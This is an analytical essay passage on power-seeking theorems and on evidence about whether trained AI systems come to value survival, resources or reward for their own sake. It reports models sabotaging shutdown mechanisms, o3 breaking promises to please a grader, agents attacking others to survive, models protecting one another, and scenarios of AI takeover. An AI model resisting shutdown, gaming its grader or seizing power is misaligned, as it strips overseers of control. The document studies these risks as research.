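Suppose a robot at a junction can go left or right. If it goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it reaches a hallway with a red, a green and a blue room, and it can enter any one of them and stay there forever. The robot aims to maximize its average reward over an endless future, so only where it ends up matters. Let the rewards for the four endings be 10, 6, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them. Shutting down gets the 10 in six of these, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. Going right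 is therefore optimal for three-quarters of the assignments, even though the robot has no built-in wish to survive.

This is what "most" means in the theorems. Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards, shuffle which state gets which, and count how often each choice is best. Whenever shutting down is best, swapping its reward with the red room's makes going right best, so going right is best at least as often as going left. Their theorem guarantees only that much, but here a direct count gives three to one. The result also depends on the robot's patience. If it cared only about its next step, it would compare shutting down with standing in the hallway, and each would be better in half of the assignments.

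They define the power of a state as the best reward an agent could get from that state onward, averaged over many possible reward functions. If the reward for each ending is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, a single ending is worth 1/2 on average, and the best of three is worth 3/4. For a very patient robot, the hallway therefore has a power of 3/4 and shutdown a power of 1/2.

But the robot then leaves the hallway for the room it likes best, and from then on its power is 1/2, the same as if it had shut down. An optimal agent in this model acquires options to use them up. The theorem therefore doesn't support the idea that an AI would want power for its own sake, and the robot behaves much as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

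Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They acknowledge that developers usually try to choose good rewards and don't pick them at random. They add that even superhuman AI systems rarely follow an optimal policy in complicated environments.

### From ideal agents to trained ones

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the optimality requirement with a weaker condition, retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Suppose a dial with six settings controls Pac-Man. At setting 1 he runs into a ghost, and at any other setting he escapes and eats some fruit. The dial doesn't maximise anything, but Pac-Man survives at five of the six settings. If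 he ran into the ghost at every setting, the dial would not be retargetable and the theorem would not apply.

The new theorem also allows for larger majorities. If every setting that leads to death can be matched with three settings of its own that lead to survival, the settings that lead to survival outnumber the others by at least three to one. The robot at the junction meets this condition because its reward for shutting down can be swapped with the reward for any of the three rooms.

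Changing the rewards can retarget an agent only if the agent is capable enough. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. One well-known learning algorithm never gets out of the first room, so changing the rewards could not send it anywhere else. A better explorer would fetch a sword from another room if the sword earned more reward than the key in the first room. They speculate that training methods are often impressive because people can use them to aim an agent at many different outcomes. If so, better methods would also produce agents with a stronger tendency to seek power.

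The result also depends on whether the agent rates moves or final outcomes. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless the first move is down the ladder. There are five possible moves, so an agent that rates moves will prefer one of the other four under most ratings, and die. An agent that rates final outcomes will usually go down the ladder, because nearly all the outcomes it could prefer lie beyond it. This limits what the theorem implies about habits learned in training, since a habit of saving one's work before a risky step may be closer to a preference for a particular move than to a plan.

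Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, took training into account more directly. After training, an AI might reach a state it has never visited and face a new choice there between accepting shutdown and staying on. AIs whose goals differ only over this choice would have earned the same reward throughout training. Krakovna and Kramar show that swapping the rewards for shutting down and staying on turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that fits the training equally well but favours staying on.

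The swap works because an agent can collect the reward for staying on repeatedly, but the reward for shutdown only once. Suppose each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. A reward of 1 at every step then adds up to 10, so an AI that gets 1 per step for staying on would shut down for a single reward of 20. After the swap, it would get 20 per step for staying on, or 200 in total, and 1 for shutting down. This example assumes positive rewards. If staying on brought a negative reward at every step, the AI would have good reason to shut down.

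The result comes closer to real training, but it still only compares goals that training does not rule out, and a network might be far more likely to learn some of these than others. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers a reason to think that training would reinforce the dangerous ones. If an AI had ambitious goals that people would reject, it would behave well as long as it expected them to penalise bad behaviour, and its high rewards would reinforce those goals. But as Kokotajlo pointed out, the goals that developers intend would earn high scores too. The argument explains how a goal that calls for power could survive training, but not why such goals would be more common.

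Turner now warns against a common reading of the 2021 work, which treats a reward function as a description of what a trained agent wants. The warning follows from his argument that trained systems may not come to care about reward, and Turner and Tadepalli include a version of the warning in a footnote. Even if most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, most networks trained on them may not try to avoid it. Turner later concluded that focusing on optimal policies at all was a mistake. He still thinks the theorems are informative about goals that an agent represents internally and uses to plan. On that reading, they help predict what an AI would do with its goals but don't explain how it got them.

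### Helping an old lady across the street

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the theorems take too little account of the people who design AI systems. He develops the point with an example in his 2026 paper. Thorstad could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500 respectively. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four outcomes, and helping her is the best option in only six of them, while a crime is best in the other 18.

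The count is the same as for the robot at the junction, but nobody would conclude that Thorstad is likely to commit a crime, or that he was lucky to turn out otherwise. He acts on the values he has. Shuffled versions of those values would matter only if he could easily have ended up with them, and his upbringing didn't instill values at random. Thorstad thinks the same could be true of an AI that learned from reasonably good examples and had a moderate understanding of morality.

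This is a good reason not to treat the count as a probability. Whether AI training resembles a decent upbringing is a separate question. Developers try to teach their systems to behave well, but they also reward them for finishing tasks, and an AI may get the same score whether or not it finished a task honestly. Thorstad's objection rightly shifts the argument to what training rewards, but doesn't settle it.

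Thorstad also points out that language models understand moral objections. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and said that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. The answer is evidence that the model knew what was wrong with the plan. It is weaker evidence of what an AI would do if it could carry out such a plan, because an AI can know that something is wrong without being motivated to avoid it. Thorstad makes this distinction himself, and says that anyone who expects an AI to know that a plan is wrong and not care has to argue for it.

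### Dreamland

Thorstad also objects that the same way of counting can favour the opposite choice. Suppose a developer replaces the robot's shutdown state with Dreamland, a set of nine rooms where the robot harmlessly counts sheep. It can walk between any two of these rooms but can never leave Dreamland. Nine of the twelve places where the robot could end up are now in Dreamland, so by the earlier reasoning, three-quarters of the assignments favour going left.

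If that prediction were sound, developers could make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. Most people would reply that a clever AI would see that the nine rooms were much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad agrees, but if so, the number of states is not a good guide to what the AI would choose. Splitting shutdown into nine states, or combining all the coloured rooms into one, would change the count without changing the AI's situation.

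The objection works against the count, but not against the ordinary observation that the count was meant to capture. An AI that is still running can usually do more to achieve its goals, and one that has shut down can't, however one divides up the possibilities. Thorstad mostly disputes what people infer from the usefulness of staying on. An AI in a better position to achieve its goals might use that position to help humanity or save the whales.

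An older theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, deals with resources instead of shutdown. As Thorstad explains it, their model divides the universe into regions, and the agent can strip one region of resources to improve another. It will strip a region it is indifferent to if the resources are useful elsewhere, and even one it cares about if it gains enough by doing so. Thorstad replies that designers could make the agent care a great deal about the region where people live, and it would then bring resources in. Designers could do this in the model by choosing a larger number, but a trained network has no such number to set, so the reply is less reassuring about real systems.

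### How little follows without assumptions about desires

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined what one could predict about an agent while assuming very little about what it wants. According to Thorstad, Gallow found only a few tendencies, and seeking power over people was not one of them. The agent would tend to keep its options open, keep its present goals (once it had settled ones) and leave less of the future to chance.

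Gallow argues that disempowering people might even reduce an AI's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. For example, an AI that had killed everyone could no longer trade with people or ask them questions. And an agent that tends to avoid giving up options won't necessarily take extreme measures to protect them.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) respond in *Misalignment or misuse?* that Gallow mostly considers single decisions, whereas dangerous power-seeking would probably take a series of them. This limitation matters because money and computing power are useful mainly for what they allow an agent to do later, so a model with only one decision leaves out most of the reason for wanting them. Gallow briefly discusses series of decisions, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find nothing there that contradicts instrumental convergence.

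Whether power is useful to every agent also depends on how it is defined. Gallow points out that one could define it as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up. Power would then be useful to every agent, but only because of the definition.

### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney looks for a definition of power that would support real predictions. In the simplest version, one position gives an agent more power than another if the agent could bring about everything it could from the other position, and more. If we know nothing about the agent's goals, we should expect it to be more likely to choose the position with more power. Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, since an agent that is still running can choose to do nothing. So does free information, since the agent can ignore it.

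Real choices are rarely so simple, because gaining some possibilities usually means giving up others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has to choose between two abilities. It can rule out one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely. Or it can favour one outcome, which then has a 25% chance, while each of the others has a chance of about 8%. An agent that is easy to please values nine of the outcomes at 1 and the remaining one at 0. An agent that is hard to please values only one at 1 and the rest at 0. Their expected results are:

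| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easily pleased agent would rather be able to rule out its one bad outcome, and the other agent would rather be able to favour its one good outcome. No single sense of "more power" predicts both choices. Tarsney proves more generally that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents will tend to choose unless we know something about their goals. An AI might face a similar choice between more computers and better defences. It would probably take the defences if it mainly wanted to avoid a few disasters, but it might take the computers if it wanted one very ambitious result.

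Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position could be better for an agent, whatever its goals. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive, and an agent might take large risks to get it. The prediction is therefore much stronger for an AI with a good chance of nearly absolute power, unless the attempt would require great sacrifices or the AI already expected to do very well without it. The prediction would be much weaker in a world with many competing powers, where even the strongest had no realistic chance of nearly absolute power.

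A takeover would give an AI nearly absolute power, so the exception covers the agents that matter most here. An AI with no drive for power could still try to take over to achieve some other goal. But the same reasoning gives it little cause to keep seeking power afterwards. An agent that can already bring about any outcome gains nothing from more power, and one that very nearly can has only a little to gain.

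Tarsney adds that one person can have power without others having less. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. This would not be very reassuring if people and an AI wanted different things and neither would defer to the other, because one side could then be sure of getting its way only if the other could not stop it.

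### Habits that training selects because they are useful

The theorems mostly describe agents that pursue goals consistently, but a trained AI might act largely on heuristics, rules of thumb triggered by particular situations. These might compete with one another without forming a single aim. Such an AI might have no overall goal that power would help it achieve, and so might never seek power.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that an AI capable enough to take over would almost certainly be able to plan. Planning is useful for a very wide range of tasks, and a network can learn to do it internally even if its developers never build in a planner. An AI that could plan would notice that power was useful.

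They add that even an AI that could not plan might seek power, because training selects useful heuristics. If taking control of more resources often helped, the AI could learn to do it without understanding why. They think it plausible that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely, and suggest that some would do it out of similar learned habits.

In support, they cite the result that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions. This again relies on counting reward functions, which Thorstad criticises, but the reply is stronger without it. Companies don't pick training tasks at random from all possible reward functions, and spare computing power helps in the long coding projects they do use.

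However, this reasoning supports only habits about as broad as the tasks that produced them. As with Agent-4's drive to get more chips, an AI that had learned to reserve a few extra machines would have to generalise far beyond that habit, or plan, before it tried to take over a power grid.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that an AI running on heuristics might be less drawn to extremes than people have often assumed, although nobody has yet confirmed this in complex environments. They say the same of an AI whose goals have a natural limit. For example, having fun tonight takes limited resources, whereas maximising pleasure could use any amount. But they expect companies to build AI systems with open-ended goals anyway, because the incentives to do so are strong.

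### When an AI already has the drive

The objections from Thorstad, Gallow and Tarsney all weaken the inference that an AI would seek power because power is useful. As Tarsney notes, Gallow and Thorstad mainly find that this conclusion lacks support and don't claim to have shown that it is false. Their objections have even less bearing on an AI that has already learned to want power for its own sake, since the lack of a theorem predicting that desire would not make it less dangerous.

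The accounts of how an AI might acquire such a drive also do not depend on the theorems. *AI 2027* and Turner's argument for intrinsic power-seeking both start from what happens when training repeatedly rewards the same useful actions. They make the kind of assumptions about training that Thorstad says the theorems lack, although he doubts those assumptions are true. He accepts that a simple game-playing agent can learn to collect keys and ignore the chests they open, but he thinks a system trained on most of human knowledge is much less likely to make such a mistake. This is a prediction about how large networks learn, so theorems about optimal agents cannot confirm or refute it.

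If Thorstad is right, the AI trained on long coding and research tasks might keep its three habits without turning them into drives. If it then took over for the sake of some other goal, it would still reserve spare machines before an experiment, because it learned to do so in that situation, but it wouldn't want to run experiments just to have a reason to reserve machines. It would investigate an unfamiliar system only when it was about to change it, and it would save its work whenever it had any.

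Such habits could outlast their usefulness, since the AI might never check whether they still helped. It might keep making backups long after the threats they guarded against were gone. But the amount of computing power it reserved would depend on the size of its projects. If it always reserved a fifth more than it needed, it would have an enormous number of spare computers if its goal called for machines all over the solar system, but only a few shelves of them if its goal called for a single laboratory.

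## Evidence that learning turns means into ends

An AI that kept making backups long after the last threat had gone might want to stay in operation as an end in itself, or it might only have a habit it had never re-examined. To tell these apart, we need a test that works for people, animals and neural networks.

### A test for intrinsic drives

A drive is intrinsic if it persists when it no longer serves any other goal. To test for this, we can remove whatever made a thing useful and see whether the agent still pursues it. For example, if Alice eats vegetables for her health, we can see whether she still chooses them over equally healthy ice cream.

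An agent might carry on for other reasons, though. It might not know that the thing has become useless, like someone who buys petrol for a generator without knowing it was stolen last night. It might have a further goal that the observer has missed, such as impressing whoever is watching. Or it might be acting from habit, which a familiar situation triggers without any desire for the result. Psychologists have found such habits in rats. After long training with a lever that delivers food, rats will often keep pressing the lever even when the food has since made them ill and they would refuse to eat it.

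The most convincing evidence that a means had become an end would come from an agent that knew the means was now useless, had to find a new way of getting it, and gave up something else it wanted in return. Very little existing evidence meets all three conditions.

### Misers, sailors and craftsmen

The philosopher John Stuart Mill described how a means can become an end in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861). Money is worth only what it will buy, but Mill observed that people often want to have it more than to spend it. Their desire for money can even grow as their desires for the things it buys fade. Mill thought that power and fame could become ends in the same way. They help people satisfy so many other desires that people come to associate them with satisfaction and then want them directly. If Mill was right, the means most likely to become ends are those that help with nearly everything,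 which is close to the definition of a convergent instrumental goal.

A rich old miser with no plans for his money might still be saving in case of a long illness or to leave something to his children. It would be clearer that money had become an end in itself for him if he knew he had a month to live, had no heirs, and still walked across town to save a bus fare.

The psychologist Gordon Allport named this idea in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). A motive becomes functionally autonomous when it no longer depends on the need it grew out of. One of Allport's examples is a former sailor who learned to love the sea while it was his living and still longs for it now that he is a wealthy banker. Another is a craftsman who can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, although neither his income nor anyone's praise depends on doing a good one. The craftsman is the stronger case, because his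 standards may lose him money. He is also much like the AI trained on long coding tasks, whose three habits began as sound engineering.

Allport also cited an experiment in which a researcher painted rats' ears with an irritant that made them scratch. Weeks later, when no irritation remained, they were still scratching far more than other rats. The scratching could easily be a habit, like pressing the lever.

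One objection is that the old motives now serve other goals. The craftsman may like to think of himself as someone who does things properly, and the banker may miss his youth more than the sea. Nobody can rule this out, since one can always suggest another hidden goal. But if the craftsman's only remaining reason is that he likes being the sort of person who does good work, that isn't much different from caring about good work for its own sake.

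### Falling birth rates

People also stop pursuing some things that are no longer useful, and large families may be an example. On many farms, children worked from an early age and later supported their parents. As schooling, wages and pensions spread, children became an expense, and people had fewer of them. The world average has fallen from about five children per woman in the 1960s to a little over two. If useful things reliably became ends, people should have kept wanting large families.

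Usefulness probably did affect how many children people had, but contraception also became easier to get, fewer children died young, and women who could earn wages gave up more income to raise a child. People can want something for its own sake and still choose less of it when it costs more. Many people in rich countries have children at great expense without expecting to profit, so their desire for children seems to pass the test, wherever it came from.

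Much of the decline also took place between generations. Allport's banker came to love the sea while he was earning his living from it. A woman who grew up in a city with a state pension never depended on children's work, so having children was never a means that could become an end for her. Falling birth rates therefore suggest that people may not acquire a desire for something that was never useful to them. They are much weaker evidence about whether people who already have such a desire lose it. An AI that had taken over would be more like the banker, because its training would already have happened.

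### Evolution, lifetimes and gradient descent

Evolution seems to offer many more examples. Eating, gaining status and learning about the world all helped our ancestors leave descendants, and people now want these things directly. They drink diet cola for its sweetness although it provides almost no energy, compete for titles that bring neither money nor mates, and study galaxies that nobody will ever visit. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using food and love as examples, that complex environments are full of subgoals that are simpler than the ultimate goal and give more frequent feedback. They add that an agent with limited experience and computing power may even do better at the ultimate goal by pursuing a subgoal instead.

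But our ancestors wanted food all along, rather than first wanting descendants and then becoming attached to food. Natural selection favoured those who wanted it. The evolutionary examples show that a process that selects for results can produce agents that want the steps that lead to those results. They don't show a mind losing sight of its own purpose, as Mill's miser did and as *AI 2027* imagines Agent-4 doing.

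Gradient descent is the usual procedure for adjusting a network's numbers in training. Like evolution, it works on results, whether or not the agent understands what it is being selected for. Genes cannot carry what a parent learned, so evolution gave newborns some rough inner rewards and fears, such as a taste for sweetness and perhaps a fear of heights, and left the rest to learning. Gradient descent instead directly changes the numbers that produce the behaviour, and the score stays outside the network. It could therefore teach an AI to reserve spare machines without giving it anything like a taste for machines.

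This is some reason to expect fewer intrinsic drives in AIs than in people, but it becomes weaker as tasks get longer. An AI that spends weeks on one project has to learn a lot and may get no score until the end. Like a young animal, it might benefit from a built-in taste for whatever is informative. That taste could become a hindrance once the AI had better ways of deciding what to investigate, and further training might then weaken it.

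Learning within a human life also differs from gradient descent because a person's inner rewards keep working, so a habit that is no longer rewarded may slowly fade. A network's weights usually stay fixed after a company stops training it. An outdated habit or desire would then remain until someone trained the AI again or the AI changed itself.

### The corner, the coin and the surplus keys

Langosco and colleagues provided the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They trained a network to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They trained another agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level.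 When the coin was somewhere else, the agent usually ran to the end without it.

A later study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), found activity inside such a network that tracked the cheese's position. The researchers replaced this activity with activity from another maze, where the cheese was at the bottom right. In most cases the mouse still headed for the top right, where the cheese had been during training. The network could evidently track the cheese and have a separate tendency to go to the corner.

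These agents learned the wrong goal, but they didn't turn a means into an end. The corner was a sign of where the cheese would be, and the mouse never used it to get cheese in the way a cook uses a knife to chop onions.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the agent needed a means to earn its reward. It earned rewards only by opening chests in a maze, and it had to collect a key for each one. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, which left half the keys useless. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the delay made its later rewards worth slightly less.

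Of these game-playing agents, this one comes closest to passing the test, because it kept pursuing a means that had become useless even though doing so set it back slightly. But it had never seen a surplus of keys, and may have treated every key as useful because every key always had been. A small network probably can't work out that five chests need only five keys. A language model that kept collecting keys after correctly explaining that they were worthless would be much better evidence of a drive.

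The agent also kept opening chests. Its pursuit of keys wasted some time but did not replace its original goal, partly because a maze contains a limited number of keys.

### Correcting a misplaced goal

Trainers can often correct such a goal by including training situations in which it misleads the agent. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to collect them wherever they were. The goal learned in the maze was harder to correct. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

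*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that a few exceptions may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner can lose at most 0.01 from its average score. If training stops whenever the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may stop with a mouse that still heads for the corner. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and the improvement in CoinRun shows that a small share of exceptions is sometimes enough.

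Their remedy uses a second program to find the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the mouse ignored the cheese, this program would keep moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learned to follow it. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, this worked better than training on randomly chosen mazes, but it sometimes failed.

A company could do something similar with computing power by including tasks in which spare machines were useless or harmful. It would need to score these tasks correctly, which the theory assumes it can do, but it would also need to think of them. It could not put an AI through a real takeover to see whether the AI stopped collecting machines afterwards.

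### Goals that outlast the training that rewarded them

Allport's banker kept his love of the sea after he changed careers. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put neural networks through a similar change. They trained 12 agents in small mazes, each to reach a different object, such as a red cross or a black ring. They then trained copies of these agents to reach a second object, which gave them 96 more agents. They tested every agent by offering it a choice between two objects, and ran each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects 100 times.

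The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, although training had never taught them to choose between objects. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. For about 90% of the pairs they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Agents also continued to value shapes and colours from the first stage of training after a second stage that did not reward those features.

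The second stage didn't discourage the old preferences either, because the new goal was the only object in the maze in these runs. An agent that still liked red crosses could do just as well. The experiment is good evidence that training can leave a harmless old preference in place. It doesn't show a means becoming an end, because reaching the red cross was already the goal in the first stage.

Brown and Young also found that if both stages rewarded the same feature, such as the colour red, agents came to value it more, and valued the new feature in the second stage much less than they would have otherwise. If large models learn in the same way, something that helps at every stage of training, such as computing power, might become increasingly attractive and leave less room for other goals. But the agents in this experiment could see the coloured shapes in their 8-by-8 maze, whereas a model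 would have to work out that spare computing power is useful.

### Models that resist being shut down

Language models can explain their choices, so it is easier to ask why they pursue a goal. But their training data also includes many stories in which people and robots fight to survive, so if a model does the same, reinforcement learning may not be the cause.

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a series of mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 did this frequently, and sometimes did it even after a warning to let the shutdown happen. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment, mainly with the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end.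 Along with the third problem came a message that the next request would shut it down. The researchers counted the model as compliant only if it made that request immediately. They ran each version 1,000 times:

| Version of the experiment | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A warning that a shutdown message might come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| A clear statement that shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
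| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

Once the model had submitted its answers, staying on no longer helped with the task, and it stopped resisting. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped at that point. By the test, this is evidence that the models resisted shutdown as a means of completing the task. Gemini's reasoning is further evidence, because whenever it failed to comply after the warning, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress.

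However, the models may not have thought that anything was at stake. In 89% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply after the warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. A weak desire to survive could also exist but be overridden by clear instructions. In a follow-up, Palisade found that clearer instructions did not completely stop the resistance. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording, found it less effective than its own, and concluded that neither set of results ruled out a mild preference for self-preservation.

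One commenter on these results argued that the models recognised shutdown as an obstacle to their goals but gave more weight to explicit instructions. This would still be worrying, because developers can't write an instruction against every harmful means an AI might discover. Another replied that the models had only noticed that a shutdown would interrupt their current task, and that this isn't evidence of a general tendency toward self-preservation. Under either explanation, the models treated staying on as a means to another goal.

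*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), a review of experiments by three research groups, likewise concludes that such behaviour can be a side effect of ordinary goal pursuit. In some of the experiments, researchers removed every ethical way out to provoke a rare response. The review also mentions Palisade's suggestion that reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding may be part of the cause. Such training could give an AI a strong drive to finish tasks, and the AI might then resist shutdown without caring about survival. After a takeover, it might look for more tasks to finish.

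### Hunger and danger in a simulated world

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) used a simulation and reached a different conclusion. They put language models in a grid world where agents used energy at every step and died when they ran out. The instructions described the world and the possible actions but didn't tell the agents to survive. In one test, two agents stood next to each other with little energy and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83%. When the instructions presented the situation as a game, GPT-4o attacked in only 17%.

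In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always obeyed when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it led through lethal poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time. But these three got only about half as far through the poison as on the safe path, so the models that often disobeyed may not have given up much chance of getting the treasure.

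Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models pick up rules of thumb about survival from pre-training, when they learn to predict text. This is plausible, but a comparison of finished models can't show which part of their training was responsible. Their percentages are also all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests they ran only about six trials per condition. If these rules came from human writing, the models could have learned to act as if they valued survival even if survival had never been useful to them.

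Imitation might also explain why some models protect other models. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to keep one another running. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying a human instinct to protect others, or might be generally averse to harming other agents. Either explanation could be true even if training had not turned a useful means into an end.

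The simulation produced one result that looks more like intrinsic curiosity. Where food was plentiful, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had more than enough energy. GPT-4o agents kept exploring, although they didn't need to explore to survive and moving used twice as much energy as staying put. But nobody had given them anything else to do, and being shown a list of possible moves may have led them to keep moving.

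### Reward

Researchers have better evidence that reinforcement learning can make models seek reward. A model that seeks a high score usually behaves like one that tries to do what its developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders preferred finishing tasks. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing the work.

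The researchers tried this on an early and a late version of o3, both from a training run without safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the researchers found a similar average trend for trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. The models' choices between authorities other than the grader changed little.

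This shows that the grader's preferences came to matter more, but not why. A model might value high scores for their own sake, or want them because low scores would lead its developers to change it. Højmark and colleagues note that their measure doesn't distinguish between these motives. To apply the test, researchers would have to convince a model that its training was over and that nobody would act on the score, then see whether it still tried to please the grader.

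The effect doesn't seem to occur in every model, either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear, and the models differ in too many ways to say why.

Whether learning turns means into ends may depend partly on how varied the training tasks are. The essay *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

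Suppose a model succeeds 10,000 times in training, and each success strengthens whatever helped. If the successes are split evenly between two kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind is strengthened 5,000 times, and a strategy that helps with both is strengthened 10,000 times. If they are split evenly among 100 kinds, the narrow habit is strengthened only 100 times, while a strategy that helps with every kind is still strengthened 10,000 times.

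The essay explores this in a toy model. Even if a model hardly ever reasons about reward at first, enough variety can make that reasoning dominant by the end of training. The rarer the reasoning is at the start, the more variety is needed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. This should make it easier to test such arguments on real models.

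Varied training might also favour seeking computing power and information, although reward has the advantage of applying to every task, as in Redwood Research's similar argument. The hypothesis also concerns how common a strategy becomes, and even a very common strategy could still be a means.

### An experiment that would decide more

Experiments have shown that networks can learn to pursue things that were only correlated with success, and that old goals can persist after the training that rewarded them ends. There is much less evidence that networks come to value power, resources or survival for their own sake. The best example for resources is an agent that collected more keys than it needed. The most carefully controlled work on survival suggests that models treat it as a means to other goals.

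A better experiment could train two copies of one language model on the same long coding projects. One copy's machines would fail at random, so spare machines would often save a project. The other copy's machines would never fail, so spare ones would be a small waste. If only the first copy later hoarded machines, researchers could attribute the hoarding to its training rather than to what both copies had learned from human writing.

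They would then let each copy finish a project, tell it that there would be no more work, and offer it machines that it couldn't use for anything. They would ask it what the machines would be good for, to check that it understood. They would also charge for the machines. If each one cost 1% of the money left in the user's budget, a copy that bought ten would waste a tenth of that money.

The number of machines a copy bought would also matter. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of AI agents, counts gathering resources as power-seeking only when an agent wants more than it needs for short-term survival. Similarly, in the coding experiment, a copy that bought a few machines and stopped might want a safety margin, while one that spent the whole budget might want as many machines as it could get.

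Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could also measure other dispositions. Researchers could use invented documents to convince one version of the first copy that spare machines always help with later work, and another version that they never do. They could also make the machines available in an unfamiliar way, for instance by having the AI negotiate with a supplier instead of typing its usual command. The possible motives predict different results:

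| Why the AI reserves machines | If it believes they never help | If it has to get them in an unfamiliar way |
|---|---|---|
| As a means | It stops | It tries only if it expects them to help |
| From habit | It carries on in familiar settings | It mostly doesn't bother |
| For their own sake | It carries on | It tries even if they are useless |

The models might detect that they were in an experiment. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes treated a preference stated in the instructions as a trap, which is one reason the researchers used invented documents instead. A negative result would also apply only to models with about this much training, because a drive might appear with more training.

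If the first copy did keep buying useless machines, the researchers could continue training it with machines that never failed and a small penalty for each spare. If it stopped buying spares after a few projects, it had probably just been slow to learn that it no longer needed them. If it was still buying them after thousands of projects, it would be much more like Mill's miser.

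## Whether the drives would outlast the takeover

Mill's miser is probably stuck with his love of money, because nobody knows how to remove such a desire from a person. An AI that had taken control of the world might be able to inspect its own network and change what it wanted. It might also spend a very long time preparing before it pursued its goals, or have to compete with other AIs. Any of these could preserve or eliminate a drive that training had produced.

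### Why an agent would protect its goals

An agent deciding whether to change its goals can judge the change only by its present goals, which is why Omohundro's chess robot would resist it. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro describes some exceptions. A system that had become very poor might accept payment to start caring about a marketer's products. A defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction, and a criminal one might agree to rehabilitation. In all these cases someone else has power over the system. After a takeover nobody would, so the AI would lose these reasons to change its goals.

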